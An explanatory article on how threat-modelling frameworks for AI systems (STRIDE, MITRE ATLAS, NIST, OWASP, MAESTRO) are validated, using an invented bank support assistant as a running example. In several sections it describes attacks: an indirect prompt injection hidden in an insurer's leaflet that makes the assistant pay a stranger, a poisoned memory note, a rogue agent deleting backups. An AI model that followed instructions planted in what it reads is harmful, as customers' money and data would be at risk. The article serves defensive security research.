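# How Threat-Model Frameworks for AI Systems Are Validated

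## Threat models, the frameworks behind them, and composite AI systems

Threat modelling means working out, ideally before anything goes wrong, how a particular system could do harm or be compromised, and what to do about it. Software engineers have done this systematically since about 1999, when Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg of Microsoft wrote down the scheme now known as STRIDE. Many other methods and catalogues have followed, including a good number in the past few years that deal with AI. Far less effort has gone into testing whether they work. In *Threat modeling*, Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020) noted that researchers seldom evaluated threat-modelling approaches scientifically, and that two earlier literature reviews had complained about the lack of validation.

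Most AI products are composite AI systems, in which one or more AI models work together with data stores, tools, other software and people. The running example is an invented support assistant for a bank. Customers type questions into a chat window and a language model answers them. The assistant reads the customer's account records, retrieves passages from a library of product documents, some of which an outside insurer supplies, and keeps notes on earlier conversations. It can also call a payment tool that moves money.

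### Terms

A threat is a way in which someone or something could make a system cause harm or could breach its security, whether or not it has happened. For example, somebody could hide an instruction in one of the insurer's documents to get the assistant to pay a stranger. A vulnerability is a specific weakness in a built system that makes a threat possible, such as a payment tool that carries out any well-formed request without checking with the customer. An incident is a recorded event in which harm or a breach occurred or nearly occurred, such as a payment that went out to the stranger or one that a clerk stopped in time.

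A threat model is the documented set of threats to one particular system, with the assumptions behind it. A threat-model framework is the reusable method, set of categories or catalogue that people use to make threat models. Some frameworks are cross-domain, meaning they cover several kinds of threat: software attacks, attacks on machine learning, privacy breaches and human error. The field uses these terms more loosely, and something listed as a threat in one catalogue may be listed as a risk, an attack or a technique in another.

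Testing a threat model is different from testing the framework used to build it. If the bank's team works through STRIDE and overlooks the insurer's document, pointing to the document is enough to show that the threat model is incomplete. The omission may not be STRIDE's fault, since the team may have been in a hurry, drawn the system wrongly, or never heard of the attack. A good threat model is also ambiguous evidence about the framework. Yskout and colleagues report that expert practitioners do not consult catalogues systematically and rely on their own experience, so an expert's excellent threat model may have little to do with the framework used. To judge the framework, one would want several teams, more than one system, and a comparison with what similar people produce without it.

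### The four questions

Adam Shostack, who wrote a standard text on threat modelling, reduces the activity to four questions. Yskout and colleagues report them as what the team is building, how it could go wrong, how the team will respond to the problems it has found, and "Did we do a good enough job?"

Validation belongs to the fourth question, whether the work was good enough. Yskout and colleagues treat this as a question for researchers as much as for practitioners, and in 2020 they wrote that the field still lacked validated metrics for answering it. They had studied twenty projects that the consultancy Toreon ran for nine customers between 2014 and 2019. Those projects relied on people's judgment. An expert reviewed the threats alone, a colleague checked the result, and everyone with a stake in the system met and agreed on the main threats. "Good enough" is a lower bar than "complete",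 which can't be checked because nobody has a full list of threats.

### STRIDE, step by step

STRIDE is an acronym for six categories of threat. Spoofing is pretending to be someone or something else. Tampering is altering data or code. Repudiation is denying an action when no record can prove it. Information disclosure is exposing data to someone who should not see it. Denial of service is making a system unavailable to its users. Elevation of privilege is gaining rights that one should not have. The procedure has several versions. In the one below, called STRIDE-per-element, analysts consider each part of the system in turn.

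The team first draws a data flow diagram, which shows the system's external entities (users and outside organisations), its processes, its data stores and the flows between them. The bank's assistant has two external entities, the customer and the insurer. Its four processes are the chat service, the language model, the retrieval service and the payment tool. Its three data stores hold the account records, the document library and the conversation memory.

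The remaining elements are the ten data flows, counting each two-way exchange as one. The chat service exchanges data with the customer, the model, the memory and the payment tool, which receives proof that the customer has logged in. The model has flows to the retrieval service and the payment tool. The retrieval service takes in documents from the insurer and reads the library and the account records. The payment tool reads and updates the account records.

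Next, the team matches each type of element to the threat categories that can apply to it. For example, someone can alter a data store, read it or make it unavailable, but the category that covers impersonating a customer does not apply to it.

| Element type | In the bank's assistant | Categories that apply | Places to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | 2 | Spoofing, repudiation | 2 × 2 = 4 |
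| Process | 4 | All six | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| Data store | 3 | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Data flow | 10 | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 10 × 3 = 30 |

The total is 4 + 24 + 9 + 30 = 67 places to look. (Some versions of the table add repudiation for stores that hold logs. None of the bank's three does.)

In the third step, elicitation, the team tries to think of threats at each place. At "customer, repudiation" it might write that a customer could authorise a payment and later deny it. At "account records, information disclosure" it might write that the retrieval service could fetch the wrong person's records. Some of the 67 places will produce no threats and others will produce several, so 67 is not a count of threats. The number of places also depends on how the team draws the assistant. Drawing the customer's message and the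 reply as two arrows would give 70 places. Drawing the model and the retrieval service as a single box would remove one process and the flow between them, leaving 58. That smaller drawing would also hide the arrow along which the insurer's text reaches the model.

Finally, the team documents the threat, the element it affects, the assumptions that make it plausible, and usually a ranking and a proposed defence. Yskout and colleagues found that when a system changes, repeating the whole exercise is often the only practical way to revise its threat model, and a record of the earlier reasoning, including the assumptions, makes the repetition easier. Toreon's projects took its experts about 69 hours on average. In one project that Yskout and colleagues broke down, 15 of 45 hours went on modelling the system and 16 on finding and analysing threats. A test in which every participant receives a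 finished diagram therefore leaves out the modelling, which took a third of the time in that project and in which people can make mistakes.

### What the AI components add

Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) point out in *Threat Modeling for AI* that nobody writes an AI model's decision rules directly. Training infers the rules from data. An attacker can therefore try to change what the model does by altering its training data or the text it reads, without touching any code.

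A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads through the same channel. According to Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, this input can include the user's question, the conversation so far, retrieved passages, tool descriptions and tool results. Someone who controls only one of these sources can still add text to the input. For example, if an insurer's leaflet contains a line, perhaps in white type, instructing any AI system that reads it to pay a certain account, the model may comply. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker doesn't enter the instruction in the chat window.

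The leaflet's place in STRIDE isn't obvious. Tampering fits badly because nobody altered the leaflet in transit. Elevation of privilege fits better, since the insurer's text ends up with the customer's power to pay. "Language model, elevation of privilege" is among the 67 places, so the procedure does make the team look in the right place. But an analyst who has never heard of the attack could still miss it.

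In data poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, planting false or malicious material in the data a model learns from or in a store it will consult later. STRIDE covers the second case as tampering with the document library, but it may not cover the first. If the bank trains its model on old support chats, a diagram of the running system does not show those chats, so the 67 places do not include them unless somebody also draws the training process.

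Memory adds a delay between an attack and its effect. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, built a prototype agent (an AI system that plans and acts with some independence) to monitor a computer network. They tampered with the log file that served as the agent's memory. The agent adapted badly, its updates slowed and its computing load rose. At the bank, an attacker could add a false note to the memory on Monday that the customer has already approved a new payee, and the note could cause harm on Friday in a conversation that contains nothing suspicious.

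The assistant also acts with a customer's authority. When it calls the payment tool, the request carries the real customer's valid login, so it would pass a check for spoofing even though the customer did not want the payment. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a case from software development in which attackers used an instruction file in the code editor VS Code to get chat agents to email internal data.

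The same input to an AI system can also produce different outputs. Dandy, in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, describes engineers who have to ship "non-deterministic systems with fuzzy boundaries". A hidden instruction might fail nineteen times and work on the twentieth, so one clean test does not show that the vulnerability is absent. Researchers who use attacks to check a threat model have to decide how many attempts are enough.

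These threats also combine with older ones. In an example from Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, an attacker uses an ordinary code-injection vulnerability to alter what a model reads, which leads to a prompt injection that affects users and other agents downstream. A team that has different specialists analyse the software and the model separately could miss an attack that passes from one to the other.

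People disagree about how much of this calls for new frameworks. Zambare and colleagues hold that STRIDE treats a system's architecture as static, so it cannot handle agents whose behaviour changes. Dandy, who writes for Shostack's own consultancy, replies in effect that the four questions apply to any system, and that engineers who work through AI catalogues keep finding things they already had from STRIDE. The bank example partly supports both sides, since STRIDE identifies most of the relevant parts of the system but supplies little of the knowledge an analyst needs to assess them. Experiments, rather than arguments from the frameworks' design, are needed to establish whether the newer frameworks supply that knowledge in a form people can use.

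### The main AI frameworks and their origins

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS groups attackers' techniques by tactic, which is the goal a technique serves at some stage of an attack, such as getting in or stealing data. It also includes mitigations and case studies. Its structure is borrowed from conventional security. According to MITRE's (2021) launch notes, 14 of the original 16 tactics came from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Civic Tech Field Guide's *MITRE ATLAS™* attributes the content to observed real-world attacks and realistic demonstrations by security groups.

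ATLAS has grown quickly from its initial 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies. By September 2025 it had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, with new material on agents that MITRE developed with Zenity, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026) gave the August 2026 figures as 16 tactics, 170 techniques (apparently counting sub-techniques), 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. Some of the newer entries apply directly to the bank. *SoK* (2026), a study of prompt-injection attacks, lists among them the poisoning of an agent's tools and of its context, with a separate sub-technique for poisoning its memory.

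*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates the ATLAS catalogue every month, so a test of ATLAS covers only one month's version. Each technique also has a maturity level that records how strong the evidence for it is. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, so an entry in ATLAS does not prove that anyone has suffered the attack.

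The US standards agency NIST takes its material mostly from research. Its report AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), last revised in March 2025, is based on a literature review, conversations with experts and the team's own work. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The same attack can appear in several categories. Indirect prompt injection, for example, is listed under violations of availability, integrity and privacy, which complicates counting what the taxonomy covers. The taxonomy leaves out failures that involve no attacker, such as an assistant misreading a customer and paying the wrong bill. Vassilev and colleagues say they do not intend it to be exhaustive.

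NIST (2026) released a draft successor to AI 100-2 on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. The draft concentrates on attacks on agents and adds a separate index for them. Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, present it as building on the AI 100-2 series, though it has a new number, SP 2400-102.

OWASP, a foundation whose volunteers publish guidance on software security, has a top-ten list for language-model applications and another for agents. The 2025 edition of the language-model list was still current on 10 November 2026, when OWASP published *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a guide for builders and defenders. The language-model list includes prompt injection, poisoning of data and models, and excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than its task needs). The agent list includes the misuse of tools and "rogue agents". *Security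 Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* gives the example of a rogue agent that deletes backups to save money. Such lists set priorities, but ten items cannot cover every threat. Yskout and colleagues nonetheless met businesses that treated addressing a "top 10" as a substitute for systematic threat modelling.

Dandy, a consultancy, reports that its clients find that the existing catalogues take a lot of effort to learn, repeat ordinary security engineering and are full of findings they cannot act on. In response, it offers PHANTOM-B, a deliberately narrow list that fits on a wallet card. Dandy has a product to promote, and its complaint rests on its own client work. But if the complaint is right, an update that makes a catalogue longer and more complete could also make it less useful.

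MAESTRO is organised by the layers of a system. Habler, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol*, list seven:

1. foundation models
2. data operations
3. agent frameworks
4. deployment and infrastructure
5. evaluation and observability
6. security and compliance
7. the agent ecosystem, where agents deal with one another

In MAESTRO, the analyst looks for threats within each layer and across layers. Habler and colleagues classify a forged "agent card", the file in which an agent advertises its abilities to others, as a threat in layers 3 and 4. They say MAESTRO extends three established methods, STRIDE, PASTA (which works from the attacker's point of view) and LINDDUN (which deals with privacy), and adds considerations specific to AI.

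Zambare and colleagues concluded from their network agent that MAESTRO is viable for mapping threats in a working system. Their two attacks showed that the prototype had vulnerabilities, but not that a second analyst using MAESTRO would have found the same ones, or that an analyst without it would have missed them. Their table of threats also assigns several to layers called "memory", "reasoning" and "planning", which are not among MAESTRO's seven layers, so they were partly testing their own adaptation of the framework.

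Narajala and Narayan's *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) presents ATFAA-SHIELD, which pairs a list of threats to agents (ATFAA) with a set of defences (SHIELD). ATFAA sets out nine threats in five domains, maps them to STRIDE, and rates their likelihood and impact. One threat covers poisoned memory and "belief loops", in which an agent retrieves a false record, acts on it and so reinforces it. To counter this, SHIELD attaches cryptographic proofs to stored data so that later changes can be detected.

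Narajala and Narayan drew their nine threats partly from OWASP's earlier work on agents and from MAESTRO, which itself builds on STRIDE. Narajala also co-wrote, with Ken Huang, the paper that applies MAESTRO to Google's protocol. Such borrowing is sensible engineering, but it makes agreement between the frameworks weaker evidence. If ATFAA, MAESTRO and the OWASP lists all contain memory poisoning, that doesn't amount to three independent discoveries, and a threat missing from the earlier works could easily be missing from the later ones too.

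## Why there is no complete list of threats to check against

Validating the bank's threat model could mean showing any of four things. Correctness means that the threats in it are real for this system. Completeness means that no threat is missing. Repeatability means that another competent team using the same framework would produce much the same result. Usefulness means that the bank makes better decisions because of the threat model.

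A threat model can do well on one of these and badly on another. A model with a single well-described threat may be correct but very incomplete. A printout of all of ATLAS would omit much less, but it wouldn't help the bank decide what to fix first. Five teams could all overlook the insurer's leaflets, and their agreement would make the method look repeatable. Yskout and colleagues also count the shared understanding people reach in the modelling sessions among the main benefits of the exercise, and scoring the finished list would not measure that.

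Completeness causes the most trouble, because testing it seems to call for a full list of threats.

### Precision and recall

Researchers usually score correctness and completeness with two fractions that come from information retrieval. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, used them to mark students' STRIDE analyses:

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

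Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of correct threats the analysts reported. FP (false positives) is the number of incorrect ones they reported, and FN (false negatives) is the number of real threats they missed.

Suppose the bank's team reports 20 threats and reviewers accept 15 of them. Precision is 15/20, or 75%, which the reviewers can work out from the report alone. Calculating recall also requires FN, the number of threats the team missed, which the report doesn't contain. If the reviewers have an answer key of 25 threats and the team found 15 of those, recall is 15/25, or 60%. If somebody then thinks of 25 more threats that belong on the key, and the team found none of them, recall drops to 15/50, or 30%, even though the team's work hasn't changed.

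An incomplete answer key can make a team's score too low if the team found threats that the key omits, or too high if the team also missed the omitted threats. Scores are probably too high more often than too low, because security specialists tend to learn from the same books and catalogues.

Precision is also hard to measure. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, argue that there is "no theoretical upper limit" to the number of valid threats. They therefore don't count false positives, and they treat a threat as valid if it fits the chosen framework, even when it matches no known weakness in the system. Scandariato and colleagues were stricter, counting a threat as correct only if it matched a leaf (one of the most specific entries) in STRIDE's published threat trees, applied under the stated assumptions,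 and was realistic. Two experts independently marked 260 threats using these rules and disagreed on fewer than 4% of them. But a real threat with no matching leaf would fail this test, and newer attacks are more likely to lack one.

### What counts as one threat

Both fractions depend on counting threats, and the count depends on how finely the threats are divided. The bank could count "a retrieved document triggers a payment" as one threat. It could also split it by whether a dishonest employee of the insurer wrote the text, a hacker altered the insurer's copy, or someone replaced the file in the bank's own library. Each version could send money to a stranger, pay the right person twice, or empty the account. That makes nine threats, and the bank might have good reason to treat them differently. A broader threat, "someone manipulates what the model reads", covers all nine as well as the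 false note in the assistant's memory.

The level of detail affects the score. A team that lists only the broad version of a threat could get credit for every related item on a detailed key, while a team that precisely describes two of the nine items gets credit for two.

The CVE Program gives public identification numbers to known vulnerabilities and has rules for counting them. The first test in its older rulebook, *CVE Counting Rules*, is whether each reported problem is "independently fixable". The programme approved the latest version of its rules, the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in August. The older test doesn't work well for threats, because fixes and threats don't match one to one. Making customers confirm every payment would hinder all nine versions of the leaflet attack and plenty of unrelated frauds. Conversely, the bank could block any one of the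 nine at the library, at the model or at the payment tool.

In a study by Scandariato and colleagues, the number of threats to find depended on how repeats were counted. Counting every applicable threat at every element of each team's diagram gave an average of 214. But STRIDE's documentation allows "reduction", in which analysts treat similar elements as one and describe a shared threat only once, and all the teams did this. With repeats collapsed, the correct and overlooked threats together averaged about 60. The teams found 21 correct threats on average, which is roughly a third of 60 but only a tenth of 214. The researchers reasonably decided against using 214 to measure overlooked threats, since nobody had set out to list the repeats. The resulting recall still depends on the counting convention as well as on what the students noticed.

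Sorting threats into STRIDE's categories doesn't supply a unit for counting them either. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* concedes that the scheme is not a rigorous classification and its categories overlap a great deal. In *Uncover Security Design Flaws Using the STRIDE Approach*, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues (2006) describe an attacker who deletes a machine from a company's list of sales systems, so that a salesperson can't register sales. They call this tampering, but allow that it could be called denial of service, and advise readers not to dwell on the terminology. That is sensible advice for engineers, but it doesn't help anyone who has to count the threats.

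At the bank, the leaflet payment could appear in at least two of the 67 places besides "language model, elevation of privilege":

- "account records, tampering", because the balance changes without the customer's consent;
- "customer, repudiation", because the log cannot settle whether the customer asked for the payment.

A reviewer could score the three entries as one threat or three.

### Combinations of components

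Hernan and colleagues acknowledge that a team that examines a system one component at a time, and deals with every threat to each, can argue that the system is secure but cannot prove it. Nobody can yet show, they write, that components that individually resist spoofing still resist it once they are connected. Threats often appear only when engineers join systems, usually because the new arrangement breaks an assumption behind one of the old parts.

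For example, the designers of the bank's payment tool may have assumed that every request began with a customer pressing a button. Connecting a language model to the tool makes that assumption false, even if the tool's code stays the same. The retrieval service fetches relevant passages, the model follows instructions, and the payment tool carries out requests that have a valid login. An analyst who examined each component separately could find all three acceptable and still miss the leaflet attack.

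The number of combinations grows quickly. The assistant's diagram has nine nodes, not counting the data flows, so an attack that passes through three different nodes could follow any of 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 ordered chains. Most are impossible because they need a direct connection that doesn't exist, such as one between the insurer and the conversation memory. If the team keeps only the chains in which each node shares a data flow with the next, in either direction, 38 remain.

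A team could review 38 chains in a day or so. But the leaflet attack involves five nodes: the insurer, the retrieval service, the model, the payment tool and the account records. There are 15,120 ordered chains of five different nodes before any pruning, and pruning relies on the diagram being right. Two services that exchange no data may still share an administrator's password, which would let an attacker move between them by a route missing from the diagram. Like the 67 places, these chains are places to look for threats, so their number is not a count of threats.

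### Attackers adapt and systems change

A complete list of threats might not stay complete. Cormac Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that attackers choose their methods partly by how much effort they take. Stealing a password by watching over someone's shoulder takes more effort than guessing it or recording keystrokes, so it may be rare but still possible. When defenders block the easier methods, attackers have more reason to use the harder ones.

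Defences can also create new threats. Suppose the bank adds a screen where the customer confirms each payment. An attacker can now trick the customer into confirming a payment to the stranger, by using a hidden instruction to make the assistant describe the stranger's account as the customer's electricity supplier.

Knowledge of attacks also grows. ATLAS changes every month, so a threat model that covered the whole catalogue could soon fail the same check, even if the bank had changed nothing.

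The bank will usually have changed something. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) proposes a tool that regenerates the threat model whenever engineers add a component, after which people review the result. This would help with changes that show up in the architecture, but it might not help if the bank replaced its language model with the supplier's next version. The architecture diagram would look the same, but the new model might follow hidden instructions that the old one ignored. According to Yskout and colleagues, how to measure whether a threat model is still accurate while the system is running remains an unsolved problem.

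Microsoft takes the opposite view in a companion post to its piece on STRIDE, saying that the threats against a given design are "static" and that any data flow diagram has a fixed set of them. This is defensible if threats are described broadly enough. A language model could always have obeyed instructions in a document, even before anyone tried it, so on this view many of ATLAS's additions are discoveries of threats that already existed. This gives validators a fixed set to aim for but doesn't tell them what is in it.

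### Threats that nobody has seen happen

If the bank's threat model includes the leaflet attack, three years without a known case could mean that the attack would never have worked, that the bank's defences stopped it, that attackers found easier targets, or that it happened and the customer never noticed a small payment. Organisations also don't report every incident they notice.

Herley points out that observation can verify a claim that an event will occur but cannot falsify it unless the claim includes a time limit. He mentions that he had used a six-character, lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That doesn't show the password is safe, since the attack may not have come yet.

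The problem is worse for rare attacks. Herley estimates that if an attack catches one user in a million each year, showing that a defence makes a difference would probably require observing millions of users for several years. At that rate, a bank with 200,000 customers and no defence would expect one case every five years.

MITRE assigns maturity levels to ATLAS techniques, but no level marks a threat as shown to be unreal. The levels rise from "feasible" to "demonstrated", for techniques that worked in a red-team exercise (an authorised mock attack) or a demonstration on a realistic AI system, and then to "realized", for techniques that an attacker has used in a real incident. It is hard to see what evidence could show that a threat is unreal. This affects precision too, because a reviewer who marks a threat as a false positive is often making a judgement of plausibility that no later observation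 could correct.

### Herley's argument and completeness

In Herley's main argument, which concerns security measures, a system is secure if it will avoid bad outcomes. A successful attack shows that a system is not secure, but no observation shows that it is secure, because an attack may still come later.

Nothing can refute the claim that a measure is necessary for security. Refuting it would require a secure system that lacks the measure, and nobody can identify a secure system by observation. However, a single successful attack on a system that has the measure refutes the claim that the measure is sufficient.

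Mathematical proof doesn't remove the difficulty, because a proof of security starts from assumptions about what attackers can and cannot do. A successful attack will expose a wrong assumption that attackers can't do something, but no observation will ever reveal a wrong assumption that they can.

Herley applies this to threat modelling. A team can derive security goals from a threat model and check whether the system meets them. But meeting them may not be enough, and an attacker who "steps outside" the model with an attack the team hadn't considered will show that it wasn't.

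A single omission can therefore refute the claim "this threat model contains every threat", but no search, however long, can confirm it. Because the claim can be refuted, the word "unfalsifiable" in Herley's title doesn't apply to it. The word better fits the sceptic's claim that something is always missing, since finding an omission would confirm that claim but finding none wouldn't refute it. It also fits the claim that the bank must deal with every entry in a catalogue to be secure. Herley concludes that new information can justify adding a defensive measure but never removing one, so wasteful measures accumulate. Catalogues of threats can grow in the same way, which may be partly why Dandy's clients complain about their size.

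The parallel between completeness claims and Herley's sufficiency claims is inexact for two reasons. First, an attack may succeed because the bank defended badly against a threat on its list, so the defences were insufficient but the list may have been complete. Second, a tester can reveal an omission from the list in a laboratory, which costs much less than waiting for a breach to reveal it.

### Claims that a test can settle

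Spring, Moore and Pym (2017), in *Practicing a Science of Security*, object to using falsification as the standard. They are responding directly to a later paper by Herley and P. C. van Oorschot. They argue that philosophers of science have largely moved on from falsification, and that researchers should make structured observations of several kinds, including case studies and experiments, and ask when these warrant a general conclusion. Meteorology, for example, is a science even though meteorologists can't stage hurricanes.

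On this view, if several teams search the bank's assistant by different methods and find nothing new, that is evidence, though not proof, that the list of threats is complete. This seems right, and it is consistent with Herley's asymmetry, which concerns what observation can establish conclusively. The harder problem is whether the searches are a fair sample, since attackers have an incentive to look where the teams did not.

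Both camps want researchers to make their claims explicit, which for completeness means stating what the threat model is complete relative to. A threat model has relative completeness if the team has considered every applicable entry of a named catalogue at every element of a named diagram, under stated assumptions. The bank can check this and show that it examined all 67 places, or every technique in the August 2026 edition of ATLAS. Absolute completeness would mean covering every way the real assistant could be made to cause harm. A relatively complete threat model can still miss attacks that are not in the catalogue, and it can miss the old support chats used for training if nobody drew them on the diagram.

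Assumptions can change the list considerably. In Scandariato and colleagues' study, one team assumed unlimited storage, which reduced the number of denial-of-service threats that applied. Another assumed that other systems shared its storage, which added information disclosure threats. Each team could have produced a complete list under its own assumptions, and the lists would still have differed. A team can also abuse assumptions to exclude a real threat. If the bank assumes that everything the insurer sends is trustworthy, the leaflet attack is out of scope even though the leaflets are still in the library. Writing the assumption down at least lets a critic challenge it.

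Another remedy is to make a prediction that could fail. Herley recommends stating the conditions under which a measure should make an observable difference. The conditions have to be definite, which rules out "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" because people can always deny that the attacker was motivated enough. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, add that calling an approximation "good enough" is unfalsifiable unless somebody commits to an explicit test. This bears directly on Shostack's fourth question.

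The bank might predict, for example, that five outside testers who can upload leaflets but haven't seen the threat model will spend two weeks on the assistant and find no route to an unauthorised payment that the threat model doesn't already include. The prediction fails if they find one. If they don't, the bank has learned only about payment threats that those testers could find in two weeks. The bank would also have to decide in advance what counts as a match between a tester's finding and an entry in the threat model. Herley and van Oorschot observe that the vaguer a claim is, the easier it is to corroborate, and an entry such as "someone manipulates what the model reads" would match almost anything the testers found.

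### Substitutes for a full list

Since nobody can supply a complete list of threats, researchers often score threat models against an expert's. In *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) had specialists analyse an AI healthcare platform and compared other people's analyses with theirs. They acknowledged that they could not prove the specialists' version exhaustive or correct. In *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025) assessed 56 machine-generated threat models against four human baselines, from novices as well as experts. Using several baselines shows how much a score depends on the choice of baseline, but it doesn't establish which baseline is right.

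Adamov and colleagues used deliberately vulnerable applications because expert models can disagree, differ in their level of detail or miss threats. The weaknesses listed for these applications certainly exist, but someone still has to judge whether a broadly worded threat matches a specific weakness. The scoring also doesn't penalize an analyst who reports a hundred irrelevant threats.

The main substitutes, and their blind spots, are these:

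| Test | What stands in for the full list | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring against experts' answers | Threats that specialists wrote down | Threats the specialists overlooked |
| Trials on deliberately vulnerable systems | Weaknesses already known to be in the system | Undiscovered weaknesses, and threats that need a different system |
| Comparison between frameworks | The combined entries of several catalogues, sometimes with an estimate of missed threats from their overlap | Threats absent from every catalogue, which the overlap may not reveal if the catalogues share sources |
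| Comparison with recorded incidents | Events that somebody noticed and reported | Attacks that nobody has tried, noticed or reported |
| Structured expert judgement | Specialists' estimates for the threats put to them | Threats that nobody thought to ask about |
| Measures of practical use | No list; researchers look at decisions or outcomes | Threats that didn't affect the decisions or outcomes measured |

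Combining several of these tests helps most when their omissions are unrelated, but the omissions are often related. Experts read the catalogues, catalogue editors read the incident reports, and people who build vulnerable applications plant flaws they already know about. An attack that none of these people has thought of will be missing from most of the lists these tests check against.

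## Scoring threat models against experts' answers

In the usual version of this test, specialists study a description of a system and list the threats they find, and this list serves as the answer key. Other people, or a piece of software, then analyse the same system without seeing the specialists' list. Markers compare the two lists entry by entry to calculate precision and recall.

Before scoring threat models, researchers must decide where the answer key comes from, whether participants draw their own diagram of the system, and how similar two descriptions must be to count as a match. Studies differ widely in these choices, which can affect a score as much as the framework does.

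### Students using STRIDE

Scandariato and colleagues observed 57 master's students who applied STRIDE over three years of a university course. The students analyzed a system for journalists, editors, subscribers and advertisers at a newspaper publisher that was moving online, using about 50 pages of documentation. They attended three lectures, worked in a supervised lab for four hours and then had about ten days to finish at home. This was more training than was usual at Microsoft, where most practitioners had two hours at most.

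In the first two years, 41 students worked in ten teams on a version of the system that had no login, logging or encryption. The average team reported 21 correct threats and 4.9 incorrect ones, and missed 38.7. Precision averaged 0.81 across the teams, and recall averaged 0.36. The teams worked slowly, finding 1.8 correct threats an hour, or 0.9 when the time they spent writing up the threats is included.

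Results varied widely around the averages. One team found 53 of the 55 threats it could have found, and another found 8 of 60. The team that found 53 had drawn the smallest diagram, with seven elements, and made the most errors, 15. Teams that worked longer did not find more correct threats.

In the third year, 16 students in four teams added authentication and authorisation to the system before they analysed it. Their diagrams averaged 47 elements, up from 14, and they spent about 74 hours on the task, up from 25. Precision was 0.76, recall was 0.31, and the rate fell to 0.5 correct threats an hour. Four teams are too few to show what the added controls did, and only one expert marked the reports that year instead of two. Still, the result makes it less likely that the earlier recall was low only because the system had no defences.

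The answer key came from STRIDE's twelve threat trees, which are branching checklists. Before marking, the two experts agreed which leaves applied to the publishing system. Each applicable leaf that a team's report failed to illustrate counted as one overlooked threat. A threat missing from the trees could therefore never count as overlooked, however serious it was. If researchers repeated the procedure on the bank's assistant with the same trees, and no leaf described the leaflet attack, a team could miss that attack and still get full marks for recall.

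The students could also consult the threat trees as they worked, yet the average team found only about a third of the threats. Scandariato and colleagues looked for particular threats that the teams kept missing and found none. They had the impression that the number of threats overwhelmed the students. The trees contain 16 leaves for information disclosure and 20 for denial of service, and the teams missed almost three times as many denial-of-service threats as they found.

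A recall of 0.36 therefore reflects how well people cope with a long catalogue much more than whether the catalogue is complete. A longer set of trees would have put more threats on the answer key, and recall might well have been lower.

The students did not seem to realise how much they had missed. They rated the first two steps of the method as easy and the last two as normal in difficulty. The teams that found elicitation harder tended to report more correct threats (correlation 0.81), perhaps because they better understood what the task involved. Asking a team whether it feels finished may therefore be an unreliable way to answer Shostack's fourth question.

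### A replication with different marking rules

In a larger experiment with 110 students, published in 2018, Katja Tuma and Riccardo Scandariato compared STRIDE-per-element with STRIDE-per-interaction, in which analysts go through the interactions between elements instead of the elements. At the bank, one interaction would be the language model sending a request to the payment tool.

In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated that experiment with 45 students in 22 teams. The students analysed a home monitoring system that warns its owner of events such as smoke or a sudden rise in temperature. Average precision was 0.40 for the teams that worked by element and 0.43 for those that worked by interaction, compared with 0.62 and 0.58 in the original experiment.

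The drop has several possible reasons. Nearly all the teams were pairs, whereas the original teams had three to five members. The teams also had about two hours instead of about four. The marking was strict about form, and an entry missing a description or a stated assumption counted as incorrect even if it named the right element and category. One team submitted 70 threats, and 63 were marked incorrect. Mbaka and Tuma traced the unusually high error counts to entries students had left incomplete, so precision in this study partly measured whether people filled in the template.

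The replication also replaced the separate answer keys used in 2018, one for each team's diagram, with a single list. One researcher merged the keys, and the two researchers then discussed and revised the result. A single list is quicker to use, but a team that divided the system up in an unusual way may have reported sound threats with no obvious match on the list.

Neither experiment found a significant difference in precision between the two variants. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the variants were equivalent, but could not establish that they were. Practitioners therefore can't use their study to choose a variant or to conclude that the choice makes no difference. Mbaka and Tuma did not measure recall, the only measure on which the 2018 experiment had found a significant difference.

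The 81% and 40% figures are not comparable measures of how often students in the two classrooms identified threats correctly, because the systems, the time allowed and the definition of a correct threat all differed. STRIDE's six categories were the same in both, so a precision score quoted for "STRIDE" is close to meaningless without the marking rules.

### Recreating a model of an AI platform

None of these students analysed an AI system, but von der Assen and colleagues tested people on one, a platform where clinicians and researchers share medical data and use it to train models. Two conventional security specialists, an AI security specialist and a data scientist wrote the answer key together. They drew the platform's architecture, searched industry reports and academic papers for attacks, and listed 44 threats.

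Seven other people, none of whom reported any knowledge of cybersecurity, then analysed the platform with the researchers' tool, ThreatFinderAI. The user draws a system using a library of 72 symbols for AI components, and the software looks up threats connected with each component without using a language model. The threats come from ATLAS, OWASP's AI Exchange and a catalogue by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

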